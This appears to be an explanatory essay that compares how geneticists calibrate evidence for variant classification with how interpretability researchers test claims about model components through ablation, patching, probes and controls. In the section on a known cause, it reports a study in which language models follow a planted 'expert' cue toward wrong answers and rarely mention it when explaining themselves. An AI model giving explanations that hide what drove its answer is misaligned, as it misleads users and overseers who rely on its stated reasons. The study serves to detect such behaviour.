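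In this calculation, the odds for a flawless assay equal its number of benign controls. An assay with fewer than 19 benign controls therefore can't provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic, no matter how accurate it is. Benign controls can be hard to find. For KCNQ1, another heart rhythm gene, *Mapping the Functional Landscape of KCNQ1 to Define Ion Channel Mechanisms* reports that ClinVar had 218 pathogenic or likely pathogenic missense variants but only 13 benign or likely benign ones. The researchers looked for more benign controls among variants that are too common in the population to cause the disease.

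### What large assays have found

After calibrating their assay, O'Neill and colleagues used it on 252 SCN5A variants from 3,335 patients with Brugada syndrome. They counted only severe losses of current as strong evidence, and milder losses as moderate or supporting. The results moved 110 of 225 variants out of the uncertain class, 104 of them to likely pathogenic. Even so, the researchers estimated that only about a quarter of people with the most damaging variants develop the syndrome.

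Newer methods can test thousands of variants in one experiment. Two research groups introduced every possible single-letter change into one region of BRCA2 and recorded how well the cells survived, one using human cells and the other using mouse stem cells with the human gene. *Combining multiplexed assays of variant effect for enhanced BRCA2 variant classification* (Hu, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared their results on 6,383 variants. Both assays had been highly accurate on known variants, but they conflicted on 1,041 of the 6,383 (16.3%), so such accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that two assays will agree about new variants.

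The BRCA expert panel's rules give no weight to conflicting results like these. Hu and colleagues pooled the raw measurements from both assays and recalculated the results. On 158 missense variants with known classifications, the pooled results correctly identified 98.9% of the pathogenic variants and all of the benign ones. With the pooled results and other evidence, the researchers could classify 92.8% of the 6,383 variants as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, likely benign or benign, compared with 12.2% without any assay data.

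The researchers also checked their results against patients. In one large comparison, missense variants with strongly abnormal results raised the odds of breast cancer about 5.5-fold. This check is valuable because it doesn't depend on earlier classifications of the variants.

Brnich and colleagues do not let an assay settle a classification alone, however strong its results. In the BRCA2 study, about a quarter of the 964 variants with strongly abnormal results remained unclassified because other evidence was missing.

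One weakness of the formula is that it gives the same weight to every result on the same side of a cut-off. *A scalable approach to resolving variants of uncertain significance* (Tejura, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that gives more weight to more extreme scores. Its evidence agreed with the known classification for 97.9% of control variants, compared with 93.6% for the original cut-offs. But the share of uncertain variants whose scores were too ambiguous to use rose from 6.8% to 20.3%.

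### Prediction programs

A prediction program scores a missense variant using information such as how little that part of the protein has changed during evolution. The 2015 guideline counted these scores as supporting evidence, the weakest level, and only if several programs agreed. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* attributes this limit to the fact that the programs have long been difficult to calibrate.

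In *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification*, Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) measured the strength of the evidence provided by the scores of 13 programs. They used 11,834 variants from 1,914 genes, all already classified as pathogenic or benign. For each possible score, they took the variants with similar scores, usually at least 100, and calculated the proportion that were pathogenic. Because pathogenic variants are overrepresented in ClinVar, the researchers gave the benign ones extra weight to match their estimated prior of 4.41%. They then found the scores at which the evidence reached each level of strength, allowing for statistical error.

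They looked at similar scores because an average over everything above a cut-off includes variants with much higher scores, and so can overstate the evidence for a variant just above it. They also started from a lower prior than Tavtigian's group, so they required higher odds, such as 33.5 instead of 18.7 for strong evidence. The table gives their cut-offs for REVEL, a program that combines the scores of several others.

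| REVEL score | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|
| 0.003 or below | Very strong for benign |
| Above 0.003, up to 0.016 | Strong for benign |
| Above 0.016, up to 0.183 | Moderate for benign |
| Above 0.183, up to 0.290 | Supporting for benign |
| Between 0.290 and 0.644 | None |
| 0.644 to just under 0.773 | Supporting for pathogenic |
| 0.773 to just under 0.932 | Moderate for pathogenic |
| 0.932 or above | Strong for pathogenic |

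Four of the 13 programs could provide strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic, and all four did so again on a separate set of newer variants. But the cut-offs that developers had recommended for three popular programs did not provide even supporting evidence. The worst was CADD, whose recommended cut-off of 20 labelled 65% of rare missense variants in the general population as damaging. According to the calibration, a score of 20 is moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

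Pejaver and colleagues advise laboratories to choose one program before seeing its score for the variant. Otherwise, a laboratory could try several programs and report the one with the most dramatic result.

Some geneticists worried that the new cut-offs would produce too much strong evidence. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* examined the genomes of 300 people in rare disease research and found that the median person had one variant with strong computational evidence of being pathogenic, and nobody had more than four.

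In *Expanding and automating the calibration of computational tools for clinical variant classification*, Pejaver, Sharma and colleagues calibrated three newer programs, AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY. All three could provide up to strong evidence that a variant is pathogenic and up to moderate evidence that it is benign, but they improved at best modestly on the programs the group had already recommended.

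Calibrating each gene separately can make a bigger difference. For MSH2, a gene linked to hereditary bowel cancer, the general cut-offs for REVEL gave evidence in the right direction for only 53% of control variants. Gene-specific cut-offs raised this to 93%, according to *Gene- and domain-aware calibration*. The same study estimated that the proportion of rare missense variants that are pathogenic ranges from almost zero to 32% across 648 genes. But only about 3% of disease genes have enough control variants for their own calibration. For many of the others, the researchers pooled controls from parts of different proteins that had similar patterns of scores.

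Using only evidence from assays and predictions, Tejura and colleagues classified 75% of 16,115 uncertain variants in 40 genes. When they applied the same procedure to variants with known classifications, the result conflicted with the known classification for fewer than 1%. However, the 40 genes are only about 1% of those linked to disease, and most other genes lack the assay data.

### Circularity

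Calibration is misleading if the truth set is not independent of the test. The simplest case is a program trained on the variants used to test it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Performance of Prediction Algorithms* compared seven programs with and without this overlap. All seven appeared to perform notably better with the overlap, and their ranking changed, so a laboratory that relied on the inflated results might choose the wrong program.

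The overlap can be indirect. REVEL uses the scores of other programs, so it can benefit from variants that those programs were trained on. Wherever they could get the lists, Pejaver and colleagues removed both a program's own training variants and those of the programs whose scores it uses. *Evaluation of in silico algorithms for use with ACMG/AMP clinical variant interpretation* addressed the overlap by testing programs on variants that entered the databases after the programs were trained.

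A program can also get good results by recognizing the gene and ignoring the variant. If nearly all the known variants in a gene are pathogenic, a program can label every variant in that gene pathogenic and usually be right. This approach will fail in a gene that has both pathogenic and benign variants. *Enhancing missense variant pathogenicity prediction with protein language models using VariPred* found this pattern in the program FATHMM. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, FATHMM scored 0.327 on a test set in which each gene's variants all had the same label, and 0.183 on a set with mixed genes.

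Even new variants are a poor test of a prediction program if geneticists used it to classify them. *Critical assessment of missense variant effect predictors on disease-relevant variant data* warns that this may be happening more often now that laboratories can give predictions more weight. As better calibration leads laboratories to use a program more, independent variants for the next calibration become harder to find. Assays have the same problem, so Brnich and colleagues require laboratories to classify the control variants without functional data.

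### Frequency in the population

A variant that makes most of its carriers ill can't be much more common than the illness. *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities* (Manrai, Funke and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a heart muscle disease that affects about 1 person in 500. It identified five variants that earlier research had linked to the disease, each carried by between 3% and 27% of black Americans. Even if every black American with the disease had one of these variants, K247R, fewer than 1% of its carriers would be ill.

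To find the highest plausible frequency for a variant that causes a disease, expert panels use four estimates. They need the prevalence of the disease, the share of cases due to the gene, the largest share of those cases that one variant could explain, and the penetrance, which is the proportion of carriers who fall ill. For a dominant disease, where one faulty copy of the gene is enough, the calculation is

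$$\text{highest carrier frequency} = \frac{\text{prevalence} \times \text{gene's share} \times \text{variant's share}}{\text{penetrance}}$$

Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 500, the gene accounts for 40% of cases, no single variant accounts for more than 5% of those, and half of carriers fall ill. The highest plausible carrier frequency for any one disease-causing variant in the gene is then 0.002 × 0.4 × 0.05 / 0.5, or 1 person in 12,500.

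The 2015 default, which calls a variant benign on frequency alone if it is above 5%, is far too high for many diseases. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the cut-offs that expert panels use instead. The cut-off is 0.1% of gene copies for MYH7, a gene for dominantly inherited heart muscle disease, and 1.5% for the gene behind phenylketonuria. The phenylketonuria cut-off is higher because the disease is recessive, so a pathogenic variant can be fairly common among healthy people who have only one copy. These cut-offs are only as reliable as the estimates used to set them, and over a third of the panels had to use indirect or deliberately cautious figures.

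A variant's rarity is much weaker evidence that it causes a rare disease than its commonness is that it doesn't. Nearly all variants that cause rare diseases are rare, but so are huge numbers of harmless ones, many of which occur in only one family. Suppose a population database lacks all the pathogenic variants a laboratory sees and half of the benign ones. Absence from the database then doubles the odds that a variant is pathogenic, which is slightly too little even for supporting evidence.

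Comparing patients with healthy people is more informative, if there are enough of both. The 2015 guideline counts the evidence as strong if a variant is about five times as common in patients and the difference is statistically reliable. *The PS4-likelihood ratio calculator* (Rowlands, Garrett and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this rule leaves out. The calculator compares how well the data fit a harmful variant (an odds ratio of at least 5) with how well they fit a harmless one (at most 1).

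If 10 of 10,000 patients and 2 of 10,000 controls have a variant, the calculator gives odds of 33 to 1 that the variant is harmful. If 100 patients and 20 controls have it, the odds are about 40 trillion to 1, although the 2015 guideline classifies the evidence as strong in both cases. If 5 patients and 1 control have it, the guideline doesn't clearly count this as evidence, but the calculator gives odds of 5.3 to 1, which is moderate evidence.

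### Misdiagnoses from unrepresentative controls

A variant's frequency is useful only if the database includes people like the patient. Manrai and colleagues searched the records of a leading genetic testing laboratory in Boston for the variants they had found too common. Between 2005 and 2007, seven patients received reports that called one of two such variants pathogenic or presumed pathogenic. All seven were of African or unspecified ancestry. In five cases, that variant was the most serious one in the report. The laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign.

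The studies that first linked these two variants to the disease had only 85 and 100 healthy controls, and neither explicitly included people of African ancestry. One of the variants, G278E, is found in 1.57% of gene copies among black Americans and 0.012% among white Americans. The chance that at least one person in a group of 100 controls has it is about 2% if they are all white and about 96% if they are all black. Manrai and colleagues calculated that using 200 controls, 10% of them black, would have given researchers about an even chance of catching the mistake.

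Guidelines at the time recommended controls with the same ancestry as the patients. Manrai and colleagues point out that this advice can mislead when the matching is imperfect. G278E came from a study in Paris whose patients were mostly European but included some people of African ancestry. If the controls were mainly European, they could not have shown that the variant was common in other populations. Manrai and colleagues therefore recommend checking every variant against data from many populations, since a high frequency in any of them is a reason to doubt that the variant causes a rare disease.

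### Counting the same fact twice

Calibration measures what one piece of evidence is worth, but two well-calibrated pieces may depend on the same fact. This is easy to overlook with population data. A laboratory might credit a variant for being more common in patients than in a public database, then credit it again for being absent from that database. This would count the same healthy people twice, a problem that Rowlands and colleagues note in the current criteria.

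Some prediction programs use a variant's frequency as an input. Pejaver and colleagues recommend programs that don't, such as REVEL, so that a laboratory can count frequency as separate evidence, at full weight.

Overlap between a prediction and the variant's location is harder to remove. One criterion counts a variant's location in a critical region of a protein as moderate evidence, worth 2 points. Evolution tends to preserve such regions, and prediction programs give high scores to changes in preserved regions. A variant there with a REVEL score above 0.932 would earn another 4 points. The total of 6 would make it likely pathogenic, even though both pieces of evidence might largely reflect the region's importance. Pejaver and colleagues therefore cap the two criteria at a combined 4 points, which leaves the variant in the uncertain class unless there is other evidence.

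Brnich and colleagues advise laboratories to use only the result of the best-validated assay that fits the disease mechanism. If two equally good assays conflict, the laboratory should use neither. The working group could not agree whether to add up the results of different types of assay, because showing that two assays measure independent functions is very hard. The BRCA2 study avoided this problem by merging two assays' measurements into a single result and testing it on known variants. Any overlap between the assays affects the accuracy of the merged result, so researchers can measure its effect without estimating the overlap itself.

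## Evidence from intervening on a component

Ablation, patching and steering are the closest neural network equivalents of functional assays. Geneticists can calibrate an assay on variants whose effects are known. Interpretability researchers know the roles of very few components, so they rely mainly on controls, which test whether something other than the claimed cause could have produced the same result.

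### What the usual tests can support

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a simple example of activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a "corrupted" prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but gives one component the activity it had on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to matter for recalling where landmarks are. Lan and colleagues define the effect of patching a component $k$ as

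$$\Delta_F(k) = F\big(M^{(k)}_{\text{patched}}(x_{\text{corr}})\big) - F\big(M(x_{\text{corr}})\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted prompt and $F$ is a measure of the behavior. A common choice for $F$ is a logit difference, such as the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Logits are the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

Ablation works in the opposite direction, because it takes something away from a run that was going well. It therefore tests whether the component is necessary, while this kind of patch tests whether the component can restore the behavior with the rest of the model's help. To test whether a whole circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything outside it. They may also test whether the circuit is minimal. If $D(M, C)$ measures how far the outputs of circuit $C$ are from those of the full model, then removing any component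 should make the match worse:

$$D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > D(M, C) \quad \text{for every } k \text{ in } C$$

| Test | What the researcher does | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Ablates the component | The model needs it for this behavior, on these prompts |
| Sufficiency | Ablates everything outside the circuit | The circuit can produce the behavior with whatever information the ablation leaves in place |
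| Minimality | Removes each part of the circuit in turn | The circuit has no idle parts |
| Specificity | Ablates the component and measures other behaviors | The damage is not general |
| Transfer | Moves the component's activity into a prompt that asks for something else | The activity carries content that the model can use elsewhere |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the activations | The direction can change the behavior, whether or not the model normally uses it |

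An experiment can show that a model needs a component without showing what the component contributes. For example, a model may need an attention head because the head holds the answer, or because it tracks where the question begins.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-known attempt to apply these tests is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

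Wang and colleagues claimed that a circuit of 26 heads does most of this task in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, "S-inhibition" heads steer later heads away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Part of the evidence came from the heads' weights. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

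To test sufficiency, they replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which they reported as 87% of the model's performance. Researchers call this kind of match faithfulness.

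To test necessity, Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. If they had relied on ablation alone, they might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Backups also cause trouble for faithfulness. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and needs only one. A circuit containing just one route would be perfectly faithful, but it would leave out half of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. It removes the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit and from the full model, and requires the two to remain similar for every choice of $K$:

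$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0$$

The circuit did well when random sets of heads or a whole class of heads were removed. But a search for the most damaging sets found gaps between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The model evidently has other ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. A smaller circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one, so the faithfulness score could not reveal the omission.

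Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it err more often. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. In a matched control, where the added sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence that the model relies on repetition, although the researchers admit that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

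It is still unclear whether the circuit is specific to its task. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, a criterion-by-criterion review of this research, notes that Wang and colleagues did not systematically test whether ablating the circuit harms unrelated tasks. If ablating it also ruined subject-verb agreement, for example, the 26 heads might handle grammar in general.

### What the faithfulness score depends on

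The 87% figure is the result of one way of removing the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that a researcher has to make:

1. How finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons.
2. Whether to ablate whole components, single connections between them, or entire paths from input to output.
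3. What to put in place of the original activity, such as zero, an average or activity from another prompt.
4. Whether to ablate at every token or only at some.
5. Whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one.
6. Whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same choices about how to ablate. In a retest of the indirect object circuit by the same researchers, ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. The score fell when they replaced activity with activity from another prompt instead of an average, and also when they ablated at every token.

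Wang and colleagues described their circuit as particular connections at particular tokens, so the most appropriate test is to ablate all the other connections at those tokens. In that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit usually favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues suggest that such a score would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in their circuit, and might have led them to include different connections.

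Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. Some were in the tens of thousands of percent, and many others were far from 100%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then calculated a percentage, but calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher figure.

Miller and colleagues think that researchers often can't say which ablation is correct until they specify the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its true mechanism is known. The program calculates what proportion of the letters so far are x's. One connection supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero destroys that information, so the connection seems to be part of the circuit. Replacing its activity with activity from another input changes nothing,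 so it seems irrelevant. Both results are right, because the first ablation tests whether the model needs the connection at all, while the second tests only whether it needs information that differs between inputs.

The same applies to the indirect object task. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that both makes the model output a name and selects which name, while mean ablation tests for a circuit that only selects the name. If a paper reports "87% faithful" without stating the ablation method, readers can't tell which claim the number supports.

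### Comparing circuits with random ones

A score of 87% is also hard to judge without knowing how well some other circuit would do. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
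- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those.

They applied the tests to six circuits from the literature. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, and both passed all three tests, which suggests that the tests are not impossibly strict. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing documentation in computer code passed only the minimality test. The indirect object circuit and a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one failed all three. The researchers could remove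 about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

The indirect object circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so its performance is not due to chance. Knocking it out also did more damage than knocking out the same number of random connections from the rest of the model.

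But another comparison casts doubt on damage as a measure of importance. Shi and colleagues replaced activity with activity from an altered prompt. Doing this to the entire model had less effect than doing it to the circuit alone, for both the indirect object circuit and the year circuit. The pattern disappeared when they used zero ablation.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it sounds. A circuit passes if the test finds no significant difference or dependence, which can also happen when the test is too insensitive to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real failure.

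### A patch that works through a dormant route

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component, such as a single direction that might represent one feature. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can succeed even if the model doesn't use that direction. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure how far the activations on prompts $A$ and $B$ extend along it, then patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

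$$\text{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \text{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input. An input of $x$ gives the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$. The output is 0 times the first value, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit is disconnected because its value is multiplied by 0. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero.

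Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 3, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden values change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 3, or 5. This is the output for an input of 5, yet the patch doesn't change the third unit, which carries the signal. Instead, it uses the variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to switch on the dormant second unit.

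Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. In the indirect object task, the S-inhibition heads signal to the name movers which position to avoid. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between some of these heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues optimized for a direction in that block that would make the model behave as if the two names had swapped places. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average.

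Two checks showed that the direction was misleading. When the researchers patched the entire block, including that direction, the model's preference for the right name rose by 8% instead of falling. When they removed the part of the direction that later layers cannot read, the effect of the patch fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. Later layers cannot read at least three quarters of the block's dimensions, so many directions could produce the same illusion.

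Makelov and colleagues concede that the mathematics would be the same if the block really did contain the signal twice, in two directions that normally cancel out. They find this implausible because they expect such a pair in every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be odd for a model to store and cancel the same signal in all of them.

Patching a direction can also work properly. In the residual stream after layer 8, the same optimization method found a direction that reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average. With the disconnected part similarly removed, the direction still reduced the logit difference by 127.5%.

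The illusion may also explain why a small change to a model's weights can alter a fact that does not seem to be stored in those weights, as other researchers had found. Makelov and colleagues showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to patching one direction, so it can also work through a dormant route. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

### Heads that are necessary, readable and repairable

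A researcher might hope to avoid such errors by combining several kinds of evidence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether that is enough. The experiment used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) and short questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. It had four steps:

1. Set each attention head's output to zero and look for heads whose loss harms one type of question more than the others.
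2. Train probes to identify the type of question from the activity of those heads.
3. Ablate a head, then restore its own activity from the same prompt and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Move the head's activity into a prompt that asks for a different computation, and see whether the model switches to that computation.

The first step covered 18 combinations of model and question type, including factual questions as a control. In 13, Quirke found a clearly selective set of five heads. Probes could identify the question type from these sets with 76% to 93% accuracy.

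In Qwen, ablating the five selected heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer to clock-time questions by 1.875 nats (natural-log units), which divides the answer's probability by about 6.5. The largest reduction for any other type of question was 0.486 nats. When Quirke ablated only the leading head, restoring its activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. These results suggest but do not establish that this head signals whether to add or subtract.

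Quirke then moved the head's activity from a prompt that asked for addition into a matching prompt that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the source answer, the correct answer to the addition prompt, rose by 1.209. It rose even more, by 1.338, in a control experiment where both prompts asked for the same computation and there was no change of operation to transfer. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones. The patch had carried over general context from the source prompt, not the instruction to add.

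The next table gives results for some of the other heads that looked promising after the first three steps.

| Model and question type | Head | Share of damage repaired at the prompt | Result of the transfer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | Source answer rose by 0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | Source answer fell by 0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | Source answer rose by 0.001 |
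| Mistral, comparisons | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | Broad effect, matched by controls |

Even the selectivity from the first step did not always last. Qwen's arithmetic heads seemed specific to arithmetic at first, but in a larger test with 120 arithmetic prompts, ablating them spoiled 9.2% of the exact answers and up to 10.0% of the answers to control questions.

Quirke ran the full transfer test in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, with 25 prompts per question type and without a complete set of confidence intervals. The main transfer tests covered only attention heads, so an MLP block or a group of components might still carry the instruction.

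The test might also have missed a transferable instruction. Quirke tried a related intervention on states that other evidence had shown to be present. In Qwen, adding a known task direction to a prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite, which is harder to override and is the situation in the transfer tests. Quirke also trained three tiny transformers to add and subtract. One formed a compact state that the intervention could use to override the instruction, succeeding at a rate of 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the best random control. The other two formed no such strong state, so they could not test the method. The experiment therefore shows that the first three kinds of evidence don't guarantee the fourth, but it doesn't show that these models have no transferable instruction.

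### A known cause and a scrambled control

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) began with an established cause. The experiment gave three language models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of choosing the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explained their answers afterwards, they rarely mentioned the expert (0.4%, 1.8% and 6.4% of the time).

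The computation that produces the explanation might use the cue without mentioning it, or it might ignore the cue and construct a plausible reason from the answer alone. To find out which, Eftekharizadeh held the answer fixed, changed the models' internal activity, and measured how far the start of the explanation moved toward what it would have been if the expert had named a different wrong option. On this scale, 1 is the effect of actually changing the cue.

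The experiment introduced three controls that other researchers could reuse. The first separates the general effect of a patch, which any foreign activity would produce, from the effect that depends on the patch's content. When Eftekharizadeh copied activity from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, the measured output moved by 0.194. Activity from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect appeared to be general. In a version with better-aligned prompts, the two effects differed by −0.0017, with a confidence interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

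The second control repeats the whole analysis with scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that represented which option the expert had named. These directions accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between cues on questions not used in the fitting, but erasing them had little effect on the explanation. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where erasing the direction moved the explanation by 0.0028, or 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This effect was small but statistically clear, and larger than that of a random direction with a similar geometry.

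Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction in the same way after scrambling the labels. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure and not from information about the cue. The study's rule, fixed in advance, required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%, and the result did not meet it. The control is imperfect because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares, but it revealed a problem that the random direction had not.

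The third control checks the size of each edit. Researchers usually give their directions the same length, but the edits can still differ greatly in size, because erasing a direction removes however much of the model's state lies along it. In the Llama-3.2-3B comparison, the edits for the scrambled direction were about 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as those for the real one, so edit size doesn't explain why the result failed.

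The other two models also failed the rule, for different reasons. In Qwen3-1.7B, the cue direction had no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the state along the direction with its value under the other cue had a statistically clear effect, but it was only about 0.01% as large as the effect of changing the cue.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed this replacement test. The effect was 0.00047, and it exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. However, the edit was about three times as large as the one for the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as the one for the random direction, which alone could explain the difference. Changing the expert's option also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer that the model is explaining, and the design cannot separate the two effects. Eftekharizadeh recorded the result as a pass under the original rule and reported these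 doubts alongside it.

Eftekharizadeh allows only the conclusion "not established" for the tests that failed. The explanation might still depend on the cue at a different place in the model, at several positions at once, or in a form that a single direction can't capture. Geneticists can conclude more from a normal assay result because they know how often the assay detects harmful variants. Without a comparable detection rate for an intervention, a negative result is little evidence about whether the component matters.

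### Controls needed for more than weak weight

An effect measured without controls is only weak evidence that a component matters, because too many other things could have caused it. The controls needed for stronger evidence depend on the claim.

| Claim | Control | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs this component | Ablate random components of the same kind, from the same layers and of similar general importance | Losing any such component would do similar damage |
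| The component is specific to this behavior | Measure the damage to other behaviors, using enough prompts to detect it | The component supports many tasks |
| This circuit is sufficient | Repeat the test with another kind of ablation and other prompts, and report the spread across prompts | The score reflects the method or a few unusual prompts |
| This direction carries the signal | Patch the whole component, and patch the direction without its disconnected part | The patch switches on a dormant route |
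| This activity carries particular content | Patch from a source with different content, or use a direction fitted to scrambled labels, and compare edit sizes | Any similar disturbance would have the same effect |

To support a claim that a component does not matter, a researcher needs a different control, one showing that the same intervention detects a known cause in a similar setting. Compiled transformers can provide known causes, but they are much simpler than the models people want to audit. Such a check may also hold for only a narrow range of prompts. In Quirke's work with Qwen, the intervention worked when the prompt left the task open but failed when the prompt specified the opposite task.

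Researchers also need to choose the component, the measure and the threshold before looking at the final data, because an effect seen while making those choices may not appear on new questions. In Eftekharizadeh's fourth model, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018 on the questions used to settle the design, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. On the final test questions, the effect was −0.0006 and the interval included zero.

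## Evidence from reading activations and from recurrence across models

Prediction programs let geneticists judge a variant without laboratory work. Interpretability researchers have similar methods, which read a model's activations without changing them. These methods usually take less compute than interventions and can cover thousands of components, but most can give plausible results even for a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have therefore begun testing them on deliberately meaningless systems to measure how high the scores go when there is nothing to find.

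| Method | What it measures | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | How well a classifier predicts a label from activations | Whether the model computed the information, and whether it uses it |
| Attribution score | The estimated effect on the output of a small change to an input or component | Whether a larger change, such as removal, would have the same effect |
| Feature with an automatic description | How well the description predicts when the feature is active | What the feature does to the output |
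| Translation of activations into text | How well another model can rebuild the activation from the text | Whether the individual statements in the text are true |

### Probes and attribution scores

Researchers have to train a probe, so part of its accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measure that part with a control task. Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. For the control task, researchers give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train a second probe to predict it. The model can't have learned these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two probes' accuracies selectivity.

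A linear probe and a small neural network both identified parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model, with about 97% accuracy. On the control task, the linear probe scored about 71% and the neural network about 93%. The neural network's 97% is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

Even a selective probe may only be finding information that was already in the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) compares this to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper uses "dead salmon" for any case where an interpretability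 method finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism.

Their remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ is the number of copies and $k$ is the number that score at least as well as the real network, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If 3 of 100 copies matched the real network, the p-value would be 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the p-value can fall below 0.05 if none match, so the test need not take much compute.

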